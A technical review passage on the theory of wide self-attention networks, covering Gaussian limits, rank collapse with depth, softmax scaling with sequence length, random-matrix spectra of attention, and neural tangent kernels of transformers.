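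Repeating the first experiment with eight tokens gave similar agreement. Another experiment passed the tokens through max(0, u), which is unbounded and so falls outside the published assumptions. Its outputs also agreed with the theory, but this is a weak test of non-Gaussian behaviour. The function makes all coordinates positive or zero, so different tokens have a correlation of 0.32, and it halves K_ii, so the scores have a variance of only 0.25. The attention weights are then nearly equal, and even with one head the limiting excess kurtosis is below 0.005, which is less than the sampling error of a kurtosis estimate from the 100,000 draws used.

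These comparisons all use a single coordinate of one token's output, so they do not test the dependence between coordinates, which is the theory's most distinctive prediction. For the experiment with two heads and four tokens, the theory predicts that the mean squared coordinate varies between wide networks with a standard deviation of about 20% of its mean.

### Heads of fixed dimension

When Sakai and colleagues fixed the head dimension d_h at 64, the divergence from the theoretical limit again fell as the width and the number of heads grew together, up to 16 heads. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because the head dimension grows with the width in its proof.

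For fixed d_h and H, letting only the width grow leads to a different mixture. The output matrix then multiplies a vector o with d_h coordinates, and the length of this vector stays random even when the attention weights are fixed. Given the head outputs, the coordinates of y are independent Gaussians, and their variance is σ_O² times the average of |o^(a)|²/d_h over the heads. A short calculation gives the excess kurtosis

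(3/H) [(1 + 2/d_h) E[V²]/(E[V])² − 1],

where V now uses scores from heads of dimension d_h. As d_h grows, this approaches the earlier formula.

The head dimension accounts for much of the departure from a Gaussian at realistic sizes. With 8 heads of dimension 64, as in the original transformer, and two uncorrelated tokens, the excess kurtosis is about 0.027 if one treats the scores as Gaussian, compared with 0.015 in the theorem's limit. With GPT-3's 96 heads of dimension 128, the two values are about 0.0018 and 0.0012.

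Both excess kurtosis values shrink like 1/H, which explains the good agreement in the simulation. At 16 heads and four uncorrelated tokens, the theorem gives 0.015 and the formula for fixed head dimension gives 0.022, so both distributions are close to the same Gaussian. At fixed head dimension, adding heads brings the simulated output closer to the theoretical limit mainly by making both more Gaussian.

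### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers one attention layer with freshly drawn weights. The layers before it may be anything a Netsor program can express, which excludes attention with 1/√n scaling. After attention, the layer may add the input tokens to the output or apply a nonlinearity φ to each coordinate. The theorem does not cover a further weight matrix W after φ. One can move the output matrix inside the weighted average because the average is linear in the values, but Wφ(y) is not a weighted average of products computed beforehand.

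The theorem, like the covariance formula for scores, applies to several texts at once. The attention weights of two texts are generally dependent, and the conditional covariance of their outputs is also random.

The number of tokens, the number of texts and the number of heads must all stay fixed while the width grows. Sakai and colleagues call the fixed length a limitation because modern models process texts with far more tokens than their heads have dimensions. In *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026) study a limit in which the length grows in proportion to the width and the number of heads stays fixed. The table of scores then grows with the network, so the argument that holds a finite list of scores fixed no longer applies.

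## Deep stacks and long sequences at initialisation

The limits so far fix the number of layers and tokens as the network widens, but real models stack dozens of layers and process long texts. At initialisation, each attention layer makes the tokens more alike, and this effect accumulates with depth. A longer sequence adds terms to every softmax, which flattens the attention weights unless the scores also grow.

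### How tokens become alike

If attention is uniform, as it is under 1/n scaling, every token receives the same vector u, a random linear image of the average token. A single attention layer with nothing added to its output therefore makes all tokens identical. Researchers call this rank collapse, because the matrix of token vectors then has rank one. Suppose the input tokens all have K_ii = 1, and let m be the average of K_ij over all pairs, including each token's pair with itself. Then m is 1/s for s uncorrelated tokens and 1 for identical ones. With all variance constants equal to 1, (u · u)/n converges to m.

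Standard scores take slightly longer. Suppose there are many heads, layer normalization restores K_ii = 1 after each layer, and different tokens all have the same similarity 1 − δ. When δ is small, expanding the softmax around equal weights gives the next gap,

δ′ ≈ δ³ (s − 1)/s².

One factor of δ comes from the remaining difference between the tokens being averaged. The other two come from the attention weights, which differ between two tokens only to the extent that their queries differ and the keys differ. Each of these differences contributes a factor of δ to the variance. For two uncorrelated tokens, the gap falls from 1 to 0.215 in the first layer, to 0.0023 in the second and to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the third.

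The number of digits to which the tokens agree thus roughly triples with each layer. In *Attention is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that networks made only of attention layers lose rank doubly exponentially with depth. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) connected this collapse to training. If all tokens entering an attention layer are the same, the gradients of the query and key matrices vanish, because changing the attention weights no longer changes the output.

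### Residual connections

Transformers add each layer's input to its output, which preserves some of the differences between tokens. Let the layer compute αx_i + u and then normalize, where α sets the strength of this residual connection. The random matrices in u are independent of x_i, so the cross terms vanish in the wide limit and (y_i · y_j)/n converges to α²K_ij + m. Normalization divides this by α² + m. Averaging over all pairs gives

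m′ = (1 + α²) m / (α² + m),

which is easier to read in the form

(1 − m′)/m′ = α²/(1 + α²) · (1 − m)/m.

Each layer multiplies the ratio (1 − m)/m by the same constant, which is 1/2 for α = 1 and 4/5 for α = 2. A fixed residual strength therefore delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If α² equals the number of layers L, the ratio shrinks by a factor of at most e over the whole network. Setting α² = L is the same as keeping the residual connection at strength 1 and multiplying the attention output by 1/√L.

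The table gives the similarity between two different tokens in a 100-token text whose tokens start out uncorrelated, assuming uniform attention and no other layers.

| Arrangement | 12 layers | 24 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No residual connection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 1 | 0.976 | 0.99999 | 1.000 |
| α = 2 | 0.119 | 0.678 | 1.000 |
| α = √L | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| α = 1, normalization before attention | 0.800 | 0.936 | 0.988 |

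In the last row, attention acts on normalized copies of the tokens, but the layer adds its output to the unnormalized tokens, which grow longer with depth. Each layer therefore changes them relatively less, and the gap between tokens shrinks only like 1/L. Giorlandino and Goldt also find that collapse sets in much later with this placement. Their recursion, which includes random attention weights and the fully connected layers between attention layers, closely predicted the measured similarity of tokens in a randomly initialized BERT.

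### When the order of limits matters

*How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) notes that signal propagation theory mainly takes the width to infinity at fixed depth. This can miss random changes that accumulate with depth, as they do when a vector is multiplied by L independent n × n Gaussian matrices whose entries have variance 1/n. Each multiplication changes the logarithm of the vector's squared length by a random amount with mean about −1/n and variance about 2/n. After L multiplications, the total change has mean about −L/n and variance about 2L/n.

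If the width n goes to infinity first, the length never changes. If the depth L goes to infinity at fixed n, the vector shrinks to zero. If both grow with a fixed ratio L/n, the squared length has a random, log-normal limit. With 96 layers of width 12,288, the logarithm of the squared length has a standard deviation of 0.125, so the infinite-width limit is a fair approximation. With 96 layers of width 96, the standard deviation is 1.41, and a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the squared length by about four.

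Residual connections can remove this conflict. If each layer multiplies its input by a fresh random matrix, scales the result by 1/√L and adds it to the input, the logarithm of the squared length has mean about 1 and variance about 4/n at any depth. The width and depth limits then give the same result in either order, and the squared length grows by a factor of e. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) concerns the same property during training.

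The result can depend on whether depth or text length goes to infinity first. With α = 1 and uniform attention, s uncorrelated tokens need log₂(s − 1) layers to reach m = 1/2, which is 6.6 layers for 100 tokens and 16.6 for 100,000. The tokens therefore stay uncorrelated at every fixed depth if the length goes to infinity first, but all collapse if the depth does. Nonlinear layers usually hide this difference, since max(0, u) makes uncorrelated tokens positively correlated.

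### Joint limits for attention

Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, let depth and width grow in proportion. Ordinary attention would collapse in this limit, so they modified it to keep the attention matrix close to the identity, made the softmax temperature depend on the width and removed layer normalization. The similarities between tokens then stay random in the limit and follow a stochastic differential equation, with the layer number as the time variable. Giorlandino and Goldt object to removing layer normalization because, without it, attention can become too concentrated if the token vectors grow.

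Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, keep softmax attention and layer normalization. They fix the width and let the number of layers go to infinity while each layer's contribution shrinks. Every layer and head draws new weights. If the heads' outputs are summed, divided by √H and multiplied by ε before the layer adds them to its input, the random contributions of L layers have total variance of order ε²L. For Gaussian weights with mean zero there are three cases:

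- If ε²L tends to zero, the tokens do not move.
- If ε²L stays constant, as with ε = 1/√L, the tokens follow a stochastic differential equation.
- If ε²L diverges, noise dominates.

Weights with nonzero mean add a systematic drift. This drift can remain when the noise vanishes, and the limit is then an ordinary differential equation. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction for residual networks, where a factor of 1/L per layer leads to an ordinary differential equation and a factor of 1/√L to a stochastic one.

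At fixed depth, a single attention head gives a scale mixture of Gaussians. In the deep limit, each layer contributes little and the central limit theorem applies to the sum over layers, so the noise becomes Gaussian even with one head. All tokens still share this noise, so they can move together.

With uniform attention and mean-zero weights, the average similarity in high dimension follows the logistic equation

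dm/dt = m(1 − m), with t = ε²L.

In its solution, (1 − m)/m decays as e^(−t). The residual recursion has the same limit, because with α² = 1/ε² each layer multiplies this ratio by 1/(1 + ε²). Koubbi and colleagues take the depth to infinity before the dimension, while the recursion takes the width to infinity first, so the two orders of limits give the same result here.

Random attention weights slow the collapse. Let f be the expected sum of a token's squared attention weights, and g the expected sum of products of two tokens' weights. If all pairs of different tokens have similarity ρ, then

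dρ/dt = (1 − ρ)(ρ + g − ρf).

When scores are very large, each token attends to a single random token, so f is close to 1 and g is close to 1/s. Two tokens then become more similar only when they attend to the same token, and the speed falls to (1 − ρ)/s. In a text of 100 tokens, uncorrelated tokens reach similarity 1/2 at t ≈ 69, compared with t ≈ 4.6 under uniform attention.

Koubbi and colleagues prove that the similarities stay near this solution with high probability if the dimension is large enough. But with standard scores of variance 1, their error bound grows exponentially with the number of tokens, so it is informative only for short texts or enormous dimensions. A second theorem drops the assumption of equal similarities but requires nearly uniform attention. A third takes the number of tokens to infinity and lets the scores grow rapidly with the dimension d. It shows that tokens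 spread almost evenly over the sphere barely move until t is of order d. This third theorem assumes that the density of tokens stays smooth and bounded throughout, which Koubbi and colleagues consider plausible but do not prove.

### Softmax over a long text

For the effect of length, let the scores of one token be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and multiply them by a number β before the softmax. Physicists would call β the inverse temperature. If β is fixed, the law of large numbers applies to the denominator of the softmax, which is close to s e^(β²/2). The sum of the squared attention weights is then close to

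e^(β²)/s.

The inverse of this sum measures how many tokens effectively receive attention. At β = 1 it is 37% of the tokens, whatever the length of the text. Among a million tokens, the largest score is typically about 4.9, but the token with that score receives a weight of only about 0.00008, because softmax divides by a sum over all million tokens.

This flattening also brings the output closer to a Gaussian. For one head and uncorrelated tokens at β = 1, the excess kurtosis of an output coordinate is roughly 105/s for long texts of s tokens, or about 0.001 at 100,000 tokens.

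Attention stays selective only if its scores grow with sequence length. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate how fast they must grow using the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced around 1980. The model describes a system with many possible states whose energies are independent Gaussians. Each state's probability is proportional to the exponential of its negative energy divided by the temperature, as in a softmax over random scores.

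Let β = c √(log s) for a constant c. The number of tokens with scaled score near y log s is then about

s^(1 − y²/(2c²)),

and each contributes s^y to the denominator. Their joint contribution is largest at y = c², where the number of tokens is about s^(1 − c²/2). If c is below √2, this number grows with s and no single token matters. If c is above √2, the text is too short to contain such scores. The few largest scores then dominate the denominator, and the sum of squared weights tends to

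1 − √2/c.

At c = 2√2 this is 1/2, as if each token attended to two others.

The scores must therefore have a standard deviation of about √(2 log s) for attention to concentrate, which is 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 5.3 for a million. Standard initialization gives a standard deviation of 1, well inside the flat regime. If the tokens have similarity ρ, part of each score is common to all keys and cancels in the softmax, so the threshold for c rises to √(2/(1 − ρ)), or 2 at ρ = 0.5.

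Below the threshold, attention without residual connections maps all tokens to the same vector, while above it each token attends to a few others determined by the random weights, a state known as entropy collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt recommend staying below the threshold and using strong residual connections. In their experiments, 60-layer BERT models failed to train when initialized in either collapsed regime.

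The calculation takes the sequence length to infinity, and the transition is less sharp in practice. The denominator obeys the law of large numbers up to the threshold, but its fluctuations are Gaussian only up to half the threshold. In simulations with width 512 and 1,024 tokens, the similarity after one layer followed the predicted pattern only approximately. With a causal mask, early tokens have few others to average over, so collapse appears mainly among later tokens.

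One remedy subtracts the average value vector from the attention output and leaves the scores unchanged. The subtraction removes the part that all tokens share. In Giorlandino and Goldt's theory it prevents rank collapse, and in preliminary experiments it let 30-layer models train where ordinary attention failed.

### The attention matrix as a large random matrix

If the sequence length grows in proportion to the width and head dimension, the attention weights form a large random matrix A. Its singular values measure how much A stretches vectors in different directions. Hayase and colleagues found the limit of these singular values for a single head, under the following assumptions.

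- The tokens are fixed, have equal length and are orthogonal to each other, so there are at most n of them.
- The query and key weights are independent Gaussians, which gives every score variance 1.
- The inverse temperature β stays fixed.

The largest singular value tends to 1. Its direction is the one in which all tokens are equal, so it corresponds to averaging. Almost all the others are of order 1/√s, so a single layer without a residual connection keeps the average token and shrinks most differences between tokens.

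To describe these smaller values, Hayase and colleagues replace the softmax by a linear expression. Let S be the table of scores and W a table of independent standard Gaussians. Apart from a few outliers, the singular values of A have the same limiting distribution as those of the matrix with entries

(1/s) (1 + β S_ij + √(e^(β²) − 1 − β²) W_ij).

The equivalence concerns the singular values and does not mean that individual attention weights are Gaussian. The first step in deriving it is to apply the law of large numbers to the denominators, which gives sA_ij ≈ exp(βS_ij − β²/2). This exponential has mean 1 and variance e^(β²) − 1. Its linear part, βS_ij, contributes β² of the variance. The remainder is uncorrelated with the score, and the dependence between its entries is too weak to affect the limit, so independent noise can replace it. The linear part contributes 58% of the variance at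 β = 1, and the two parts contribute equally at β ≈ 1.12.

### Why independent entries give the wrong spectrum

In 2025, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner modelled the attention matrix by drawing independent entries and normalizing the rows. The squared singular values of such matrices follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Different scores of orthogonal tokens are uncorrelated, and any fixed number of them become independent in the limit, but the singular values depend on all s² scores together.

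The average fourth power of the singular values of S/√s shows the difference. It equals

(1/s³) Σ S_ij S_i′j S_i′j′ S_ij′,

where each term multiplies the scores at the four corners of a rectangle in the table. For independent entries, only degenerate rectangles with two equal rows or columns contribute, and their sum tends to 2. For query–key scores, the expected product at the corners of a proper rectangle is 1/d_h. That is tiny, but there are about s⁴ rectangles, so together they add s/d_h.

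With 2,048 tokens and head dimension 128, the average fourth power of the normalised score matrix's singular values is about 18, compared with 2 for a matrix with independent Gaussian entries. The score matrix is the product of a 2,048 × 128 matrix and a 128 × 2,048 matrix, so its rank is at most 128, whereas a matrix with independent Gaussian entries has full rank. The softmax adds full-rank noise, which partly hides this structure. For the centred attention matrix at β = 1, multiplied by √s, the average fourth power is about 21.9, compared with 5.9 for independent entries.

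Simulations by Hayase and colleagues with 1,000 tokens and β = 1 agree with the linear model once the three largest singular values are removed. The true matrix has more outliers than the model, and the theorem does not describe them. The approximation fails when the scores are much larger. At β = 50, each token attends almost entirely to one other token, and the squared singular values nearly equal the numbers of tokens attending to each column, which follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1.

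Hayase and colleagues argue heuristically that the approximation fails when β is of order √(log s). The squared singular values below the largest are of order e^(β²)/s, and they become comparable to 1 when β reaches that order. The random energy model gives the same order of growth by a different argument.

### Several heads in the proportional limit

*Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, October 2026) extends the result to a fixed number of heads and to the output after the value and output matrices. As for a single head, they subtract the uniform average from each attention matrix and replace the rest with scaled scores plus noise. The squared singular values of the resulting output have the same limit as those of the true output. The tokens must again be orthogonal and the queries Gaussian, but the value and output weights need not be Gaussian. These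 weights may depend on the keys if they are independent of the queries and do not stretch any vector too much.

The proof fixes the keys, values and output weights. The rows of scores are then independent Gaussian vectors, because each row has its own query. The exponential makes the rows non-Gaussian, but replacing them with Gaussian rows of the same covariance does not change the limiting singular values. The off-diagonal entries of that covariance are approximately β² times the similarity of the two corresponding keys, which is how the linear part of the scores enters the limit.

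The approximation is accurate at realistic sizes. For random layers with the dimensions of seven existing models, the average relative error in the squared singular values was between 0.24% and 2.82%. With GPT-3's dimensions, 2,048 tokens and 96 heads, the error was 0.62%.

In the theory, sharing key and value matrices across several heads reduces the number of parameters without changing the limiting singular values, if the number of heads and all widths stay the same. Using one matrix for both keys and values within each head also reduces the number of parameters but changes the singular values. If one freezes the random attention layer and trains only a linear model on its output, these values determine how fast the training loss falls. Sharing across heads then preserves the average learning curve.

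### How fast scores should grow with length

The rate √(log s) depends on the scores being Gaussian. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, give a rule for any list of scores with a single maximum. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose scores lie within t of the maximum, and define

Λ = the largest value of log N(t)/t over all t > 0.

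The difference between the two largest attention weights vanishes if β grows more slowly than Λ, while the top token receives all the attention if β grows faster.

A token whose score is t below the maximum has e^(−βt) times the top token's weight, and there are at most e^(Λt) such tokens. When β is much larger than Λ, the reduction in weight more than offsets the number of tokens at every t. When β is much smaller than Λ, the tokens at some t together outweigh the top token.

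For independent Gaussian scores, Λ is of order √(log s). If one score exceeds all others by the same fixed gap Δ, then N(t) jumps from 1 to s at t = Δ, and Λ is log s/Δ. Each token's score with itself exceeds its scores with other tokens in this way when the query and key matrices are equal and all tokens are equally similar.

Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, find that the critical β grows as a power of s in another geometry, where the query is fixed and the keys are drawn at random on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with d fixed. Softmax effectively compares only keys within a distance of about 1/√β from the query. The expected number of keys within that distance is of order s β^(−(d−1)/2), which stays constant if β grows like s^(2/(d−1)). At this rate, a few nearby keys share the attention in random proportions. If β grows more slowly,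 the output is a local average around the query, and if it grows faster, the nearest key takes all the weight.

| Scores | Critical growth of β | Increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians | √(log s) | 1.41-fold |
| One score ahead of all others by a fixed gap | log s | 2-fold |
| Random keys on a sphere in 64 dimensions | s^(2/63) | 1.25-fold |
| Random keys on a sphere in 3 dimensions | s | 1,000-fold |

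The Gaussian and spherical laws are compatible because they apply at different sequence lengths. The score between a fixed query and a random key on a sphere is nearly Gaussian near its centre, but it cannot exceed a fixed maximum. In standard deviations, that maximum is √d, while the largest of s Gaussian scores is about √(2 log s). The Gaussian law applies while √(2 log s) is much smaller than √d, and the spherical power law applies once the text is long enough for many keys to lie close to the query. For a million tokens in 64 dimensions, √(2 log s) is about 5.3 and √d is 8, so neither limit is exact.

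Methods for extending language models to longer texts also increase β at different rates. Hayase and Karakida classify them by the exponent ξ in β ∝ (log s)^ξ, which is 1 for SSMax and 2 for YaRN. In their tests, Qwen-7B-Chat, which has a training window of 8,192 tokens, predicted text best with ξ = 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and ξ = 2 at 32,768. They also calculated exponents from the growth of Λ, using only the model's attention scores, and got about 2.3 and 1.75 for these lengths.

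A smaller model, with 124 million parameters, learned β separately for each position. The learned values grew with exponents between 0.35 and 0.46, while the exponents calculated from the attention scores were between 0.52 and 0.69. The scores in both models come from trained networks and need not resemble the Gaussian scores of a random network. The rule requires the scores as input, so predicting the right growth rate in advance would require a theory of how training shapes them.

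## Training with nearly fixed features: the kernels of attention

The limits so far describe networks with random weights. Training changes the weights, but in a wide network each may need to change only slightly, because so many act together. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, and a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel, determines what it learns. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

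### From gradient flow to kernel regression

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, such as a whole text, and let θ contain all trainable weights. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′).

It measures how much a small training step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x.

Suppose there are N training inputs x_1, …, x_N with targets y_1, …, y_N, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors f(x_i) − y_i. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the weights at the rate

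dθ/dt = −Σ_i ∇_θ f(x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i).

By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i).

This equation holds for every network, but Θ usually changes along with the weights. If Θ stays constant, the equation is linear and has an explicit solution. Let X stand for the list of training inputs and Θ_XX for the N × N matrix of their tangent-kernel values. At time t the training outputs are

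f_t(X) = y + exp(−Θ_XX t) (f_0(X) − y).

The part of the error along an eigenvector of Θ_XX with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt), so the smallest eigenvalue determines how long training takes. If all eigenvalues are positive, the network eventually fits the training data exactly, and its output at a new input is

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + Θ_xX Θ_XX^(−1) (y − f_0(X)).

The initial outputs have mean zero over random initializations. The average prediction is therefore Θ_xX Θ_XX^(−1) y, which is the formula for kernel regression.

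A network with one hidden layer shows why Θ can stay constant. Let f(x) be 1/√n times the sum of v_j φ(u_j · x) over n units, where all v_j and all entries of u_j start as standard Gaussians. Then

Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ_j [φ(u_j · x) φ(u_j · x′) + v_j² φ′(u_j · x) φ′(u_j · x′) (x · x′)].

This is an average over units, so it converges to a constant by the law of large numbers. Each weight's gradient is of order 1/√n, so each weight moves by about 1/√n during training and the average hardly changes. The output still changes by an amount that does not shrink as n grows, because the small effects of all n units add up. Jacot and colleagues proved this for deep fully connected networks over any bounded training time, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) recounts. Other choices of scales and learning rates let the features change.

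### Bayesian prediction uses the other kernel

Bayesian inference uses the Gaussian process at initialization as a prior and conditions it on the data. The average prediction is K_xX K_XX^(−1) y, where the Gaussian-process kernel K replaces Θ. Davidovich and Ringel note that K also applies to noisy gradient descent that samples from the Bayesian posterior, while Θ applies to gradient flow.

The two agree if we train only the output weights v_j. The tangent kernel then has only its first term, which converges to K, and gradient flow turns each random network into a draw from the posterior.

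If all weights train, the predictions differ from the Bayesian ones. For a network with one hidden layer, φ(u) = max(0, u), variance constants 2 and 1, and two inputs with correlation 0.5, the Gaussian-process kernel is 1 for each input with itself and 0.609 for the pair. The tangent kernel is 2 and 0.942, respectively. If the target for one input is 1, the Bayesian prediction for the other has mean 0.609 and variance 0.629. Gradient flow gives mean 0.471 and variance 0.648 across random initializations. This variance cannot be smaller than the Bayesian one, because the Bayesian formula gives the best linear prediction of one random output from the others.

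### How close a finite trained network comes

*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) bounds the error of these formulas for fully connected networks with one hidden layer of width n. The squared Wasserstein distance of order 2 between the network's output at a test input and its Gaussian limit is at most of order log n/n at any training time, including times that grow as a power of n. The bound on the distance itself is of order √(log n/n), so widening the layer from 1,000 to 4,000 units reduces the bound by 45%.

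The theorem requires φ and its derivative to be bounded with bounded slopes, which excludes max(0, u). It also requires the limiting tangent kernel to be positive definite on the training inputs and the width to exceed a threshold. That threshold grows roughly like N³ when the inputs and targets are of ordinary size and the smallest eigenvalue is fixed. The result does not cover deep networks or attention.

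### What each matrix contributes in an attention layer

Hron and colleagues derived the tangent kernel of an attention layer with many heads. In the earlier notation for two texts, with all variance constants equal to 1, the Gaussian-process kernel of the layer's output is

K^out_ab = Σ_ij K_ij E[A_ai A′_bj].

The output matrices contribute exactly K^out_ab to the tangent kernel, because the gradient with respect to W^O is the vector of head outputs. The value matrices contribute the same amount. Their gradient combines the output weights with the sum of the tokens weighted by A_ai.

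Queries and keys affect the output only through the scores. Let u_i be one coordinate of W^O v_i in a given head, and let ū_a be the average of these numbers under the attention weights of token a. Raising the score p_ai changes that coordinate of the head's output at the rate

g_ai = A_ai (u_i − ū_a).

The gradient of p_ai with respect to W^Q combines token a with key i, so the gradients of p_ai and p′_bj have inner product K_ab K_ij in the limit. The query matrices therefore contribute

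K_ab Σ_ij K_ij E[g_ai g′_bj].

The key matrices add the same amount again. Both contributions vanish under rank collapse, when every g_ai is zero.

For a text of two uncorrelated tokens with K_11 = K_22 = 1, a token's tangent kernel with itself has the following contributions.

| Matrices | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Output | 0.637 |
| Value | 0.637 |
| Query | 0.148 |
| Key | 0.148 |

Queries and keys together supply 19% of the total. If the identity replaces softmax, all four contributions are equal.

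Weights in earlier layers add three more terms. If Θ_ij is the tangent kernel of the layers below, they contribute

Σ_ij Θ_ij E[A_ai A′_bj] + Θ_ab Σ_ij K_ij E[g_ai g′_bj] + K_ab Σ_ij Θ_ij E[g_ai g′_bj]

through the values, queries and keys respectively.

With 1/n scaling, all terms involving g vanish because the scores respond too weakly to changes in the weights. The attention weights therefore keep their initial values throughout training in this regime.

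### Why the tangent kernel needs many heads

With 1/√n scaling, the expectations in these formulas are limits of averages over heads. If the number of heads H stays fixed, the tangent kernel remains random at any width. In the two-token example with one head, the standard deviation of the output and value terms across networks is 20% of their mean, the same ratio as for the output's variance.

The query and key terms vary far more. In one head, the query term is

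2A²(1 − A)² (u_1 − u_2)²,

where A is one of the two attention weights. It contains the square of a single Gaussian number, which alone has a standard deviation of 1.41 times its mean. Averaging over 8 heads still leaves at least 50%, and 96 heads leave at least 14%. Two wide networks with few heads can therefore train under noticeably different tangent kernels.

As the number of heads H grows, training changes each score by only about 1/√H, so the attention patterns barely change. The combined effect of these small changes on the output does not shrink as H grows. Hron and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel converges at initialization. Showing that it stays constant during training requires a separate argument.

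### The image and review tests of 2020

Hron and colleagues tested both kinds of kernel on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They computed the kernels of infinitely wide networks with eight convolutional layers followed by one attention layer, and converted the class labels to numbers to use regression. They used 6,000 of the training images to choose settings. The table gives test accuracies in percent, including other researchers' earlier results with pooling.

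| Last step before the output | Gaussian-process kernel | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 65.54 | 66.27 |
| Global average pooling | 77.85 | 77.39 |
| Local average pooling | 80.36 | 79.71 |
| Attention by content and position | 80.55 | 79.93 |
| Attention by position, with a residual connection | 80.72 | 80.10 |

The best attention kernel beat local pooling by 0.36 percentage points, or 36 test images. Its attention weights depend only on the distance between pixels, so the gain is weak evidence about attention that compares contents. The tangent kernel did slightly worse than the Gaussian-process kernel in every reported comparison with pooling or attention. However, Hron and colleagues chose the attention kernels' settings based on the accuracy of the Gaussian-process version.

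The second test used IMDb film reviews, with 25,000 positive or negative reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. Pretrained vectors represented the words. A linear model on the average word vector reached 84.98% accuracy, and adding two fully connected layers raised this to 85.82%. Attention before averaging gave 86.09% with either kernel. The best trained models at the time reached 97.4%.

Attention helped more when the word vectors were poor. With 3,200 training reviews and 50-dimensional vectors, the tangent kernel with attention reached 81.06%, compared with 73.00% for the linear model. Convolution did about as well, at 80.31% with the tangent kernel and 81.00% with the Gaussian-process kernel.

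All the attention kernels in these final tests used 1/n scaling, so the tests do not show whether the query and key terms of the tangent kernel help prediction.

### Guarantees for trained attention since then

Later work has mostly sought guarantees for finite networks. In 2023, Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent trains a shallow transformer with 1/√n scaling to fit its training data if the width grows with the square of the number of examples. Their proof assumes that tokens have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples.

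Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, need a width that grows only like log N. Their network has m heads with genuine softmax attention. Each head uses one fixed query vector and passes its result to a single hidden unit, and the network adds up the units and divides by √m. Because the number of heads equals the width, the tangent kernel has a constant limit. After τ steps, the average squared error on the training data is at most a constant times

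D²/√τ + √(D log(N/δ)/m) + √(D³/m), with D = d + log(m/δ′),

where d is the token dimension and δ + δ′ is the probability that the bound fails. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples at most doubles the number of heads needed to keep the middle term fixed.

The bound does not depend on the length of the text, because the gradient with respect to the attention parameters contains the covariance matrix of the tokens under the attention weights, which stays bounded however many tokens there are. The bound requires the target to belong to a class of functions that the tangent kernel represents well. It also requires the training method to keep the features nearly fixed, which Arda and colleagues do by projecting the weights back whenever they move too far from initialization.

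Other recent results also depend on control over the tangent kernel. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) reduces training linear attention to kernel regression, provided the error of the linear approximation stays small. According to *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026), the loss falls exponentially under gradient flow as long as the attention layers' tangent kernels stay well conditioned. Good conditioning is hard to guarantee beforehand, but one can check it during training. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel of a pretrained transformer decoder remains stable during fine-tuning if the decoder is wide enough.

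### Does linearized attention ever reach this regime?

Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, argue that attention stays far from its tangent-kernel limit. Their attention step has no trainable weights. It computes XXᵀX, where the rows of X are all the training images, scaled to length 1. Each image becomes a sum of all training images, weighted by their similarity to it. A network with one hidden layer then learns from the transformed images.

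If G = XXᵀ contains the dot products of the original images, those of the transformed images form G³. The ratio κ of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue therefore becomes κ³. From this, Minoza and colleagues derive the width requirement

n ≥ constant × κ⁶ N log N/ε²

for a relative error ε in the tangent kernel. They measured κ at about 1,200 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8,700 for CIFAR-10, which gives widths above 10²⁴ and 10²⁹.

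The proof shows that such widths are sufficient, not that they are necessary, because it only finds a width at which an upper bound on the error is small. It also requires the error to be small compared with the smallest eigenvalue, which is much stricter than requiring accurate entries. In the experiments, the transformed images again have length 1, so each entry of the tangent kernel is an average of n independent terms, each either zero or the similarity of two images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a width of about 133,000 makes all 1.8 billion distinct entries for MNIST accurate to within 0.01 with 99% probability.

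Minoza and colleagues also measured the distance between trained networks and the tangent-kernel prediction. On CIFAR-10, as width increased from 16 to 4,096, this distance rose from 3.7 to 12.6 for the network with the attention step and fell from 246.2 to 56.9 for the network without it. The network with attention was closer to the prediction at both widths.

The training method could explain the rise. The ten-class experiments used cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer, whereas the kernel-regression formula assumes squared loss and gradient flow. Adam's first steps change each weight by about the learning rate, here 0.001, regardless of width. The hidden weights started with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a few dozen steps can change them completely.

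The width requirement does not carry over to softmax attention. When Minoza and colleagues used softmax, all transformed images pointed in nearly the same direction. The attention scores are dot products of unit vectors divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so on MNIST no score exceeds 0.036 and the weights are almost uniform. Tokens in a standard transformer have length of order √n, which keeps the scores from shrinking in this way.

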